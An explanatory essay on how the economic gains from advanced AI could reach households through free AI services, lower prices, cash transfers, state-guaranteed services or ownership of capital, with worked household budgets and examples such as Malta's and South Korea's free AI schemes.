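# Free AI services, income or ownership: ways to share the gains from advanced AI

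## How gains from AI can reach a household

If machines take over much of today's paid work, people will have to decide who gets the proceeds or leave that to markets. Economists and AI researchers mostly discuss this in terms of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work and has effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires machines to outperform humans at every economically valuable task. Output would grow under either definition, possibly very fast, but most households live on wages, and an economy that needs few workers may pay little in wages. The gains could still reach households as cheap or free AI services, as cash, or as a share in the capital that earns the profits.

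Free AI services and dividends can be worth the same to a household but leave it with different amounts of cash. For example, two families each earn $40,000 a year from work. The first also uses free AI services (a tutor for the children, medical and legal advice) that it values at $20,000 a year. The second uses none of these services but receives $20,000 a year in dividends. Counting money and services together, each family has $60,000. But both spend $20,000 on rent and $15,000 on food, heating and transport, which leaves the first family with $5,000 in cash and the second with $25,000.

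Suppose the rent rises by $6,000. The first family now needs $41,000 for necessities but has only $40,000. The second can cover the increase and still has $19,000 left over. If the job ends instead, then leaving aside savings and unemployment benefit, the first family still has an excellent tutor but has no money. The second can still pay the old rent, but must sell some shares to buy food.

Free services do help indirectly in a crisis. A legal assistant can draft an appeal against the rent increase, and a careers adviser may shorten the search for work. The example also makes ownership look better than it is, because a household would need $500,000 of shares to receive $20,000 a year at a dividend yield of 4%.

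### Four routes and one formula

A short formula shows where the two families differ:

**real resources = (W + T + K) / P + S**

W is income from work, T is transfers from the state, K is income from capital, and P is the price level. S is the consumer surplus from free services, which is their value to the user in money minus what the user pays, in this case zero.

Gains from AI can reach a household in four ways: higher wages, higher transfers, higher capital income or lower prices. A free service is the extreme case of lower prices. The household spends nothing on it, so its benefit appears in S.

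Some of that benefit may free up cash. A family that switches from a $100-a-month tutor to a free one can spend that $100 on something else. This saving counts under P, because the family's old basket of purchases now costs less. A family that could never afford a tutor may gain just as much by its own estimate, but its whole gain falls under S, the difference between what the service is worth to the family and its price. Researchers can estimate S, for instance by asking what payment people would accept to give up a service, but the family cannot spend it, save it, borrow against it or use it to pay rent.

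Growiec and colleagues define disposable income in much the same way, as the sum of a lump-sum transfer and after-tax income from wages, domestically owned capital and domestically owned AI. Their equation has no term for free services, so it would put the first family $20,000 behind the second. They also suspect that AI companies currently keep prices low to grow quickly. If they are right, part of today's S depends on a pricing strategy that could change.

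### Sen's entitlement approach

Development economists studying famine faced a harsher version of this problem. In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) distinguished how much food there is from who can obtain it. His best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. He argued that a shortage of food could not explain it. Most people in Bengal suffered little hardship, while landless labourers, rural artisans and fishing families could no longer afford the food that others went on buying.

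Sen calls this kind of command over goods "entitlement". A person starts with what she owns, including her capacity to work, and can turn it into other things by trade or production. Her exchange entitlement is the set of all the bundles of goods she can get this way. She faces starvation when none of those bundles contains enough food. The set can shrink if she loses her job, her wage lags behind prices, or the state cuts a benefit. It can also shrink if other people get richer and bid up the price of food. This last case applies most directly to AI. If the owners of AI companies bid up the price of housing, a family whose gain came as free tutoring has no extra money to bid with.

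Sen's less simple forms of entitlement include property that a person may enjoy but not trade. A free AI account is close to that. It can improve a family's life a good deal without adding much to what they can get by exchange.

His framework also supplies an argument for help in kind. When food prices jump, a sharecropper can still eat his share of the harvest, while a farm labourer paid in money may find that even a guaranteed wage buys very little. Similarly, a family with a guaranteed flat would cope better with a jump in rents than a family with a fixed cash payment. A free tutor would not protect the family in this way, because tutoring was not what it risked losing.

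Sen credited social security, rather than high average incomes, for the absence of famines in rich countries. Without it, he wrote, unemployment at the levels Britain and America had around 1980 would have led to widespread starvation. In the formula, social security is part of T, which supported households when W fell.

### Exposure

Sen's way of thinking suggests a measure for a single household. Its exposure is how much its consumption of necessities falls when a given shock strikes. For the two families, before they touch savings, claim benefits or sell assets, the yearly figures are these:

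| Shock | Family with free services | Family with dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Rent rises by $6,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Job ends | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Dividends halve | $0 | $0 |
| Job ends and dividends halve | $35,000 | $25,000 |
| AI provider withdraws its free services | $0, if none is a necessity | $0 |

Exposure is always to a particular shock, so no household has a single score. The fourth row matters because bad events tend to come together. A slump that puts someone out of work may also lower the value of the household's shares. The condition in the last row also matters. If the first family has dropped its doctor and relies on the AI for medical advice, the service has become a necessity, and losing it counts towards the family's exposure.

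### Outside options and bargaining power

A household also has to make deals with employers, landlords and suppliers. Its bargaining power depends heavily on its outside option, which is what it would have if it refused the deal.

Suppose a worker and an employer can produce $100 together. Each first gets the value of their fallback, and they split the rest equally. If the worker's fallback is worth $10 and the employer's is worth nothing, they split the remaining $90, and the worker gets $10 + $45 = $55. If the worker's fallback rises to $30, they split the remaining $70, and the worker gets $30 + $35 = $65. Each extra dollar of fallback adds 50 cents to what the worker gets, even though the worker never uses the fallback.

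Income that a worker receives with or without the job raises the wage if an extra dollar means more to a poor person than to a comfortable one. The bare arithmetic above leaves out that difference, so the income improves both options, taking the job and refusing it, by the same amount and the wage doesn't move. Economists often model the difference with a logarithm, and the bargaining with a rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Under these assumptions, a worker with a fallback of 10 settles for a wage of about 41. An unconditional income of 50 raises that wage to about 50, because the worker can afford to hold out.

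The family that receives a dividend has money to live on, at least for a time, while it waits for a better job offer. The family that receives free AI services has help with its job applications but no such income. If it gets into a dispute with the company that supplies those services, the company may be able to switch them off.

### Who earns and owns what in late 2026

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work; the rest goes to owners of capital. In the United States, it was 52.7% for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The peak was 66.2% in late 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income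 in the economy, was 49.6% in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half on that measure since records began in 1929.

AI cannot account for most of the fall in labor's share, because most of it happened long before chatbots. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. Pay can still rise while the share falls, as long as it rises more slowly than output. Over the year to the third quarter, real hourly compensation rose by 0.7% and output per hour by 2.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

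Whether labour's share of income keeps falling depends on whether AI complements human work or replaces it. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel give the example that a third hammer adds little when there are only two hands to swing them. As long as production needs people, accumulating capital makes labour scarcer and raises wages. If AI leaves some important tasks to people, the labour share could even rise. If machines can do everything, this effect disappears, and Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to owners to approach 100%. Similarly, in the model of Growiec and colleagues, human work keeps a stable share of income as long as AI remains a tool, but loses it once AI can do all essential tasks alone.

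In the second case nearly everything turns on who owns capital, and few people own much. Economists summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Their breakdown of those shares, as of 2023, is stark:

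| Households, by wealth | Part of household-owned public stock |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. The stock market's rise since then has done little for the bottom half, which held 1.1% of stocks and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

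Trammell and Patel calculate that under full automation, if everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 towards 0.75, the current Gini for wealth. The highest income Gini recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect the figure to exceed 0.75 because people hold different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to running robots or data centres. Many AI start-ups are private companies whose shares small savers cannot buy. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

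Households that do own stocks could lose wealth if prices fall. Stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, more than at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

Job market data are mixed. *3 Things NCCI Is Watching in the Economy* (2026), from a US body that collects workers' compensation insurance data, reports that job growth averaged 137,000 a month over the latest three months, up from 28,000 in the previous three. In early December, International Business Times reported that weekly claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest since 1969. But Prior (2026) called November's job figures a shock in *Workers' Share Of U.S. Income Hits 1929 Low*, and businesses raised output at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter without adding any hours of work.

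We can't tell for certain from these totals what is happening to white-collar hiring, where many people look for the first effects of AI. Benefit claims mostly come from people who lose jobs, so they can stay low if firms keep their office staff but stop hiring graduates.

### Five proposals

The main proposals differ in which part of the formula they change.

- *Market services*: companies compete to sell AI services cheaply or give them away, which lowers P and raises S.
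- *State-guaranteed services or computing power*: under universal basic services the state provides essentials such as care, transport or housing free to everyone, and under universal basic compute each person gets an allotment of AI computing power to use, sell or give away.
- *Universal basic income*: the state makes a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person, which raises T.
- *A sovereign wealth fund*: the state owns shares and uses the returns to pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska does, or to fund public services, as Norway does.
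- *Universal basic capital*: each citizen holds income-earning assets in their own name, which raises K, perhaps with limits on selling them.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the last three by how much control over capital they give citizens, with basic income lowest and personal stakes generally highest. Growiec and colleagues expect personal stakes to reduce inequality lastingly, as would a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. They judge policies by the spread of incomes, which doesn't include the value of free services or show how a family would get through a bad year.

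## Cheap and free AI services, and how far they stretch a household budget

Some economists and AI executives expect markets to spread most of the gains from AI without any special scheme, such as a tax or a fund. They expect competition to lower prices, so people get more for their money. A household would benefit as soon as someone in it used an AI app. In the formula, P falls and S rises, even if W, T and K stay the same.

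### The case for leaving it to prices

The best-known historical evidence comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In 2004 he estimated that innovators keep only 2.2% of the value their innovations create for society beyond the cost of producing them, according to Boudreaux (2014), *Nordhaus on the Sharing of the Benefits of Market-Driven Innovation*. If a new process creates $100 of such value, the innovator keeps $2.20 and everyone else gets $97.80, mostly through lower prices. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion for 1948 to 2001.

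The innovator's share is small because a head start seldom lasts. Rivals copy the process or find a way round the patent, and the price falls towards the new, lower cost of production. Buyers benefit from the lower price for decades, whereas the innovator's extra profit disappears after some years.

AI prices are already falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, as tracked by the research group Epoch AI, fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on an exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold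 a year and cites others that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test.

The fall is steepest just after a new ability appears, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 5-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that competition soon removes the premium companies can charge for a new ability. Some of that competition comes from models that anyone can download and run at home. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models of all by a year or less.

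Investors have noticed that tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers, are getting cheaper. Roytburg (2026) identifies this as the crack in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. We would expect this if Nordhaus's pattern holds, because customers would gain more than shareholders.

Not everyone who welcomes falling prices thinks they are enough. Boudreaux's argument is about innovation in general, and he headed his original 2004 post on Nordhaus "What a Bargain!" The economist Alex Tabarrok, responding to the Epoch figures in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), sums up the new models as "Smarter and cheaper" but makes no claim there about who will end up with the gains. *Commodifying Thinking* quotes a 2024 statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that his company wanted everyone to have "very capable AI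 tools" at little or no cost. But Altman also proposed, in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, taxing large companies and land to give every adult a yearly payment in shares and dollars. Elon Musk, who also predicts abundance, adds a "universal high income".

They have reason to want more than low prices. Nordhaus's estimate covers an economy in which most people could find work, and it doesn't show how the 97.8% was divided between rich and poor. Lower prices save people money in proportion to what they already buy. If legal fees halve, a family that spends $4,000 a year on lawyers saves $2,000, but one that doesn't use lawyers saves nothing. And if AI created $10 trillion of value a year, a 2.2% share would still give a few companies $220 billion.

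The 13-fold figure tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, so the newest models could still stay expensive. Roodman and Bye also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, and he guessed that the curve would be much flatter if it included those losses.

### What free AI is worth to its users

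The price of a free service doesn't measure its value, so researchers have to ask users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,491 American users of AI chatbots in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw a single sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

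Willingness to accept is the smallest sum for which someone would agree to give up a service. The researchers chose this measure over willingness to pay because the respondents already had the tools. The two measures can differ widely. Someone with $50 left at the end of the month can't pay $200 for a chatbot, but can turn down $200 to give one up. A high figure therefore shows that a person values the service, but it is little evidence of how much money they have.

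Since each person answered for only one sum, the researchers had to estimate the whole curve from the sample. They used a logit model, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no answer to a number:

**share who accept an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))**

They fitted α and β to the answers. The median willingness to accept is the offer p that half of users would take, which makes α + β ln p equal zero, so p = e^(−α/β). To find the mean, they plotted the share of users who would refuse each offer and measured the area under that curve from $0 to $500.

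In March 2026, the mean per user was $124.50 a month and the median was $11.48. Multiplied by 12, these come to $1,494 and about $138 a year.

The mean is far above the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. Twelve percent of respondents refused even $500. If we count each of them at exactly $500, they add $60 to the mean, nearly half of it. The median doesn't depend on how much more than $500 they would want. Half of all users would do without AI for a month for less than $12.

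Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the national total by multiplying the mean by 115 million users (56% of Americans aged 18 to 64) and by 12 months. This gave $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025, when the mean was $98 and the median $3.39. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* tracks the estimate and put it at $183 billion in July 2026. The average valuation fell slightly after March, so all of the growth since then came from new users.

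The companies collect far less than these sums. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025, about a twelfth of the surplus in America alone. The researchers say this fits Nordhaus's finding, although revenue is a rough stand-in for an innovator's profit, especially in an industry where many firms lose money.

How often people use AI predicts its value to them better than anything else. The median value is about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, and using AI at work adds about $9. Income predicts the value only weakly, and a college degree makes no clear difference. If rich and poor users put similar dollar values on AI, the benefit is a much larger share of a poor household's budget, which favours free services as a way to help poorer people. The $1,494 is 3.9% of what the poorest fifth of American households spend in a year and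 0.9% of what the richest fifth spend.

The researchers caution that the offers were hypothetical and that people who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than most. They also list problems that make the estimate too low. The $500 cap hides the highest valuations, losing AI for a year could hurt more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month, and respondents may forget the AI built into search engines and customer service. The total also leaves out harms such as "digital addiction" and the loss of expertise.

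Using the $172 billion in the formula raises two more problems. Almost half of the respondents used AI for work. If a month without it would reduce their pay, part of the value they reported belongs under W, and adding it to S would count it twice. The survey also asked people to imagine giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student might want $100 to be the only one in the class without a chatbot, but much less if the whole class gave it up.

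### Counting free services at cost

Official statistics mostly miss free chatbots because GDP records sales. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026), a staff working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, tries out a way to include them. The method treats free content as barter, in which users get content in exchange for looking at advertising or handing over personal data. It counts the free version of a chatbot as marketing for the paid version and values it at what it costs to provide. If an answer costs the company one cent, it counts as one cent, even if it saves the user a $300 lawyer's bill.

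The Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* uses this method to estimate that companies provided $1,489 billion of free content in 2025. AI is only part of that sum, which also covers television, websites, search and everything else that advertising or marketing pays for. Some of the content goes to businesses. Including the part that consumers use would raise measured economic growth by 0.22 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. The paper identifies AI as the likely cause of the acceleration.

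Most of the extra growth comes from falling prices. From 2015 to 2025, free content added 0.15 percentage points a year to real growth, which adjusts for prices, but only 0.03 points to growth in dollars. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the price of AI-created content fell by 41% a year from 2022 to 2025, relative to prices in general. This is much less than a 13-fold annual fall, which equals 92%, partly because half of their index follows the price of cloud computing. They expect even this slower decline to level off soon.

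The Stanford figure measures what users gain and the Bureau's method measures what companies spend, so the two shouldn't be added together. The barter method also adds to household income an imputed payment for looking at adverts and supplying data. If the official accounts adopted it, a family's measured income could rise even though the family had no more money for rent.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that free digital content made up about 3% of the economy in 2025, although Americans spent nearly a third of their time online.

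### Where household money goes

A household can't save more on a service than it was spending on it. If a family spends 2% of its budget on AI and the price falls 13-fold, it saves 1.8% of its budget. A second 13-fold fall saves it only another 0.14%. To save the family much more than that, AI has to replace other purchases or make them cheaper.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), the average American household spent $81,905 in 2025. The table sorts this roughly by what AI might do to each kind of spending:

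| Possible effect of AI | Kinds of spending | Average in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it | Education, reading, entertainment, medical services, miscellaneous items such as legal and accounting fees | $8,376 | 10% |
| Makes it cheaper | Food and drink, tobacco, clothing, furniture and household help, vehicles and other transport except fuel, health insurance, medicines and medical supplies, personal care | $36,056 | 44% |
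| Changes it little, because land or energy is scarce | Rent and the costs of owning a home, utilities, fuel | $25,060 | 31% |
| Not directly affected | Pension and Social Security contributions, life insurance, gifts and donations | $12,412 | 15% |

The top row is generous, since it assumes AI replaces every university course, concert and dental appointment. Hands-on care also stays scarce, but the survey's categories spread it across the first two rows, under medical services, health insurance and household help. Producing food takes a good deal of land and energy. The replaceable share would reach 15% only if we added everything households pay for health insurance.

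By contrast, the average household spent 8.0% more on shelter in 2025 than in 2024, while consumer prices overall rose by 2.6%. Some of that extra spending may reflect better or larger homes, but cheap AI clearly hasn't brought housing bills down.

Poorer households spend more of their money on things that AI can't easily replace. Meyers, Paulin and Thiel, in the Bureau's report on 2024, give the yearly change for each income group in dollars and in per cent, which is enough to work out the levels. Housing costs for the poorest fifth rose by $620, or 4.4%, to about $14,700. Total spending came to about $35,000, so housing took 42% of it. The poorest fifth also spent $5,105 on transport, according to FRED's *Expenditures* (2025), a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The matching FRED series for food at home gives $3,843. Together with the averages for everyone, the shares are:

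| Share of spending, 2024 | All households | Poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, including utilities and furnishings | 33% | 42% |
| Food, including restaurants | 13% | 16% |
| Transport | 17% | 15% |
| Healthcare | 8% | 10% |
| Entertainment, education, reading and miscellaneous | 8% | 8% |
| Everything else | 20% | 10% |

The first four rows account for about 82% of the poorest fifth's spending, against 71% for all households. Cheap AI can reduce spending in each row a little, for instance by comparing insurance quotes or planning a week's meals, but someone still has to provide the flat, the food and the bus.

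The contrast is greater in poor countries. In Nigeria, food alone took about 57% of household spending in 2019, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. A free chatbot could be worth more there than in America to a family with no doctor or good school nearby, but almost all of that value would fall under S.

### Baumol's cost disease

Things that machines can't make more efficiently tend to become more expensive relative to everything else as the rest of the economy advances. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s with William Bowen. In their famous example, a string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece by Beethoven as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's, because otherwise few people would become musicians.

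In a hypothetical town, an hour of work produces either one chair or one hour of care. Both jobs pay $20 an hour, so a chair and an hour of care each cost $20. New machines then let a worker make ten chairs an hour, and wages at the chair factory rise to $40. Care homes must now pay $40 as well, or their staff will leave for the factory. A chair now costs $4 and an hour of care costs $40, so an hour of care, which used to cost as much as one chair, costs as much as ten.

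People in this town are better off because their wages have doubled, so they can afford as much care as before and many more chairs. That's why Baumol didn't think the disease made care unaffordable for society as a whole. It does make care unaffordable for people whose income hasn't kept up, such as a pensioner who still lives on the old $20.

AI could weaken this effect by keeping carers poor. Care gets expensive because carers have better-paid alternatives. If AI removes those alternatives, many people will look for work in care, and their competition will hold down both wages and the price of care.

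Land, by contrast, can stay expensive while ordinary pay falls, because lower wages don't create more good locations and rich buyers can still compete for them. Energy is in between, because people can build more power stations, but slowly and at a cost.

### When 15% of a budget becomes free

Suppose a household spends all its income, and AI makes 15% of its purchases free. What used to cost $100 now costs $85, so with the full $100 the household can buy 100/85 = 1.176 times as much of everything else, or 17.6% more.

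But if its income also falls by 30%, the household has $70 for things that used to cost $85. It can buy 70/85 = 0.824 times as much, or 17.6% less. More generally, if s is the share of the budget that becomes free and d is the share of income that the household loses, then

**purchases of everything else, compared with before = (1 − d) / (1 − s)**

The household breaks even when d equals s. If services that took up 15% of its budget become free, it can lose 15% of its income and still buy as much of everything else. If it loses more, it will have to cut back on something it pays for, however good the free AI services are.

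Higher prices for scarce things, such as housing, can also offset the gain. The average American household spends 31% of its budget on rent, the costs of owning a home, utilities and fuel. A 20% rise in these costs would shrink the 17.6% gain to about 10%, and a rise of about 50% would eliminate it. For the poorest fifth, who spend 42% of their budget on housing, a 36% rise in housing costs would eliminate the gain.

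Defenders of the market route can reply that an income loss of 30% is an arbitrary assumption, and that progress has usually lowered prices for many people while cutting pay for only a few. When a technology replaces tutors, for example, every parent gets cheaper tutoring and only the tutors lose pay, so most families come out well ahead.

For the economy as a whole, though, the gain depends on whether the workers AI replaces find other work. Suppose all spending ends up as somebody's pay, 15% of it goes to tutors, advisers and entertainers, and AI then does their work for free. Their customers have 15% of total income left to spend on other things, but the displaced workers have lost the same amount, so people in total can buy no more food or housing than before. The 17.6% gain appears only when the displaced workers start producing other things, because 100 workers then produce these things,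 where 85 did before. If they find no other work, some households gain cash and others lose it, and the overall benefit is limited to the extra tutoring, advice and entertainment that people get for free.

### Could robots widen the replaceable share?

The share is 10% or 15% if AI works only on screens. AI that controls robots could also build houses, grow food, drive buses and help people out of bed. Altman argues in his essay that if robots build a home on land you already own, using local materials and solar power, the home costs little more than renting the robots.

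Cheaper construction may help poor households more than chatbots do. If building and upkeep account for half the cost of housing, and robots cut that half by 50%, housing becomes 25% cheaper. The poorest fifth would then save over 10% of their budget, at least as much as if AI replaced everything in the top row of the spending table.

It would also take longer, because robots need motors, batteries and power, and the prices of physical things fall slowly compared with the price of software. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of AI has fallen 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, and 54 times faster than that of electricity did in the century up to 1973. Most people live in existing homes, so cheap construction lowers their rent only when there are enough new homes to compete with the old ones. Planning rules can prevent those homes from being built, even if the robots' work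 is free.

Altman's condition is that the household already owns the land, which is the hardest part of a home for a tenant to obtain. Where building plots are limited, cheaper construction lets buyers offer more for the plot. If a family can pay $300,000 for a home and the cost of building it falls from $200,000 to $100,000, the seller of the land may be able to raise the price from $100,000 to $200,000, leaving the family with no savings. The family would save a good deal where the authorities release more land or allow taller buildings.

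Robots would also raise both sides of the formula, because the more work they can do, the more goods become cheap (s rises) and the more people lose their wages (d rises). If robots did nearly all the work, most things would cost little more than the land, materials and energy that went into them, but a household with no wages would still need money for those.

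## Services or computing power guaranteed by the state

A company that gives away a service can later charge for it, make it worse or shut it down. Some people therefore argue that everyone should have a right to certain services, perhaps including AI, and that the state should either provide them or pay someone else to. How much such a right protects a household depends on what the state guarantees.

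### Universal basic services

*Social prosperity for the future* (Portes, Reed and Percy, 2017), a University College London report, proposed free public services in seven areas: healthcare, education, legal services and democracy, shelter, food, transport and information. Britain already had a free health service and free schools, so most of the new spending would go on the other areas. According to The Week's *Could universal basic services stop ‘rise of robots’?*, the plan included more than 1.5 million new rent-free homes for people most in need and a third of all meals for 2.2 million of the poorest households. The article presented the plan as an answer to job losses from automation.

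The Scottish Community Alliance (2018) reported that the Institute for Global Prosperity's plan would cost £42 billion a year, or 2.3% of Britain's GDP, which is about £640 per person. People would fund it by paying income tax on more of their earnings. The institute put free local transport at £5 billion, assuming use rose by 260%, and basic phone, internet and television at £20 billion. This leaves £17 billion for homes, meals and everything else.

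So nearly half the money would pay for phones, internet and television, which take up a small part of most budgets. The homes would help the people who got them far more. If the family with free AI services in the first example had a rent-free flat instead, losing the job would cost it $15,000 of necessities, the same as the family with dividends, rather than $35,000. But it would have to give up the flat if it moved away for work.

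A follow-up report by the same institute added childcare and adult social care, and concluded that free services would be of most value to people on the lowest incomes, according to openDemocracy's *Universal services more effective than a Universal Basic Income, argues new report*. Anna Coote and Andrew Percy argued for free services at greater length in a 2020 book, *The Case for Universal Basic Services*. A benefit worth £1,000 is 10% of an income of £10,000 and only 1% of an income of £100,000, whether it comes as a service or as cash. To show that services are better than cash, their supporters therefore need a further reason, for instance that the state can build homes more cheaply than tenants can rent them.

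### A right to AI

OpenAI has proposed adding AI to the list. It set out a "Right to AI" in a 2025 Semafor essay, *To get AI right, it should be a right*. It returned to the idea in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper of proposals that it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the paper compares access to AI with literacy, electricity and the internet, and calls for free or low-cost options.

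The right would cover only basic AI. OpenAI writes, in a passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", some of which may need to be controlled for safety. The right also means little until someone decides how much AI each person gets and who pays. OpenAI would be an obvious supplier, and a critic called OpenAI's paper "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals" in Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*.

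*Position: The Right to AI* (2025) uses the phrase "right to AI" in another sense, to mean that people affected by AI have a right to criticise it and help govern it. Free accounts wouldn't give them that right.

*To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) makes a more definite proposal, in which every American would get a monthly allowance of tokens to spend with any certified AI company. The Treasury would buy the tokens in bulk, using a levy on the revenue of large AI developers or money from an existing fund for broadband access. Frazier's example is Maria, who owns a taqueria in Texas. Her landlord's lawyer used AI to draft an eviction notice and her insurer used it to reject a claim, while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges.

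Some people argue in 2026 that households need productive access to AI as well as income, because someone like Maria needs AI to run a business and defend it. Even people with a comfortable basic income, they say, could be shut out of starting firms or designing things if only large organisations could use the best tools. *The Participation Economy*, a 2026 OpenAI paper for G20 ministers, raises a similar worry about AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

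People with money can buy AI without a state guarantee, as long as companies are willing to sell it to them at a price they can pay. They can't buy the strongest systems if those are off limits for safety reasons, but a right to basic AI would not provide access to them either. A guarantee adds most when computing power is scarce and large firms outbid everyone else for it.

### Malta and South Korea

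By late 2026 two governments had gone beyond proposals. In May, Malta and OpenAI (2026) announced that citizens who complete an AI course developed by the University of Malta would get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot. They can choose Microsoft 365 Copilot instead, according to Thian's *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*. After the year ends, a family that has come to depend on the subscription may have to pay for it.

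South Korea's scheme, "AI for all", is much bigger. It will launch on 15 December with free services from teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The services include general chatbots and agents that connect to government systems. The government has promised all 51 million residents access without usage limits, and the scheme runs through 2030, according to Stan's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026).

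The science minister said the technology would be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). President Lee Jae-myung suggested that users could also receive a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI. If the dividend were paid in money, part of the benefit would move from S to T in the formula.

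An "unlimited" service could prove expensive. The government planned to lend each operator 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimates that 256 chips could serve 18.4 million people a day if each asks four questions, answers average 500 tokens, and peak demand is six times the average. But agents use far more tokens than chatbots. If each person instead gave an agent work that took a million tokens a day, the same chips could serve only about 37,000 people. The operators would then have to slow or limit the service, or find more money.

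*Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), from the Korea Economic Institute of America, points out that access to AI is the part a government can provide simply by deciding to. Whether people benefit depends on how AI affects their work and how employers, banks and officials use it in decisions about them.

### Why economists usually prefer cash

An in-kind transfer is support given as a good or service instead of money. Suppose the state spends $20 a month on an AI subscription for a woman who values it at $12. If the state gave her $15 in cash instead, she would be $3 better off and taxpayers would save $5.

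The general argument for cash is that people can use it to buy the service if they want to, so it leaves them at least as well off as the service would. Cash and the service are equally good for someone who would have bought that much of the service anyway. If a family already spends $150 a month on AI, a $100 AI credit frees up $100 for food. If it would have spent only $10, the credit frees up $10, and the other $90 can only go on AI it wouldn't have paid for.

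This matters for AI because many users place a low monetary value on it. Half of those Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed would accept less than $12 to give it up for a month.

Governments nevertheless give a great deal in kind. In the United States, only about a third of transfers were in cash in the early 2000s, according to *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2008). Currie and Gahvari review the possible reasons for giving in kind and think the most important is that taxpayers care what poor people consume. Many voters who accept unequal incomes still want everyone to have enough food, decent housing and medical care.

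In one of their numerical examples, a rich person has an income of 525 and a poor person 100, and the rich person cares a little about how much of some good, such as healthcare, the poor person gets. The best arrangement for both is that the rich person pays for 125 units of healthcare for the poor person, at a price of 1 each. If the poor person received 125 in money instead, she would buy only 112.5 units and spend the rest on other things. She would prefer the money, but the rich person would prefer to give healthcare.

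OpenAI's comparison of AI with literacy appeals to the same feeling. If voters would pay for every child to have an AI tutor but not for a larger cash benefit, the choice is between a tutor and nothing, so the usual argument for cash doesn't apply.

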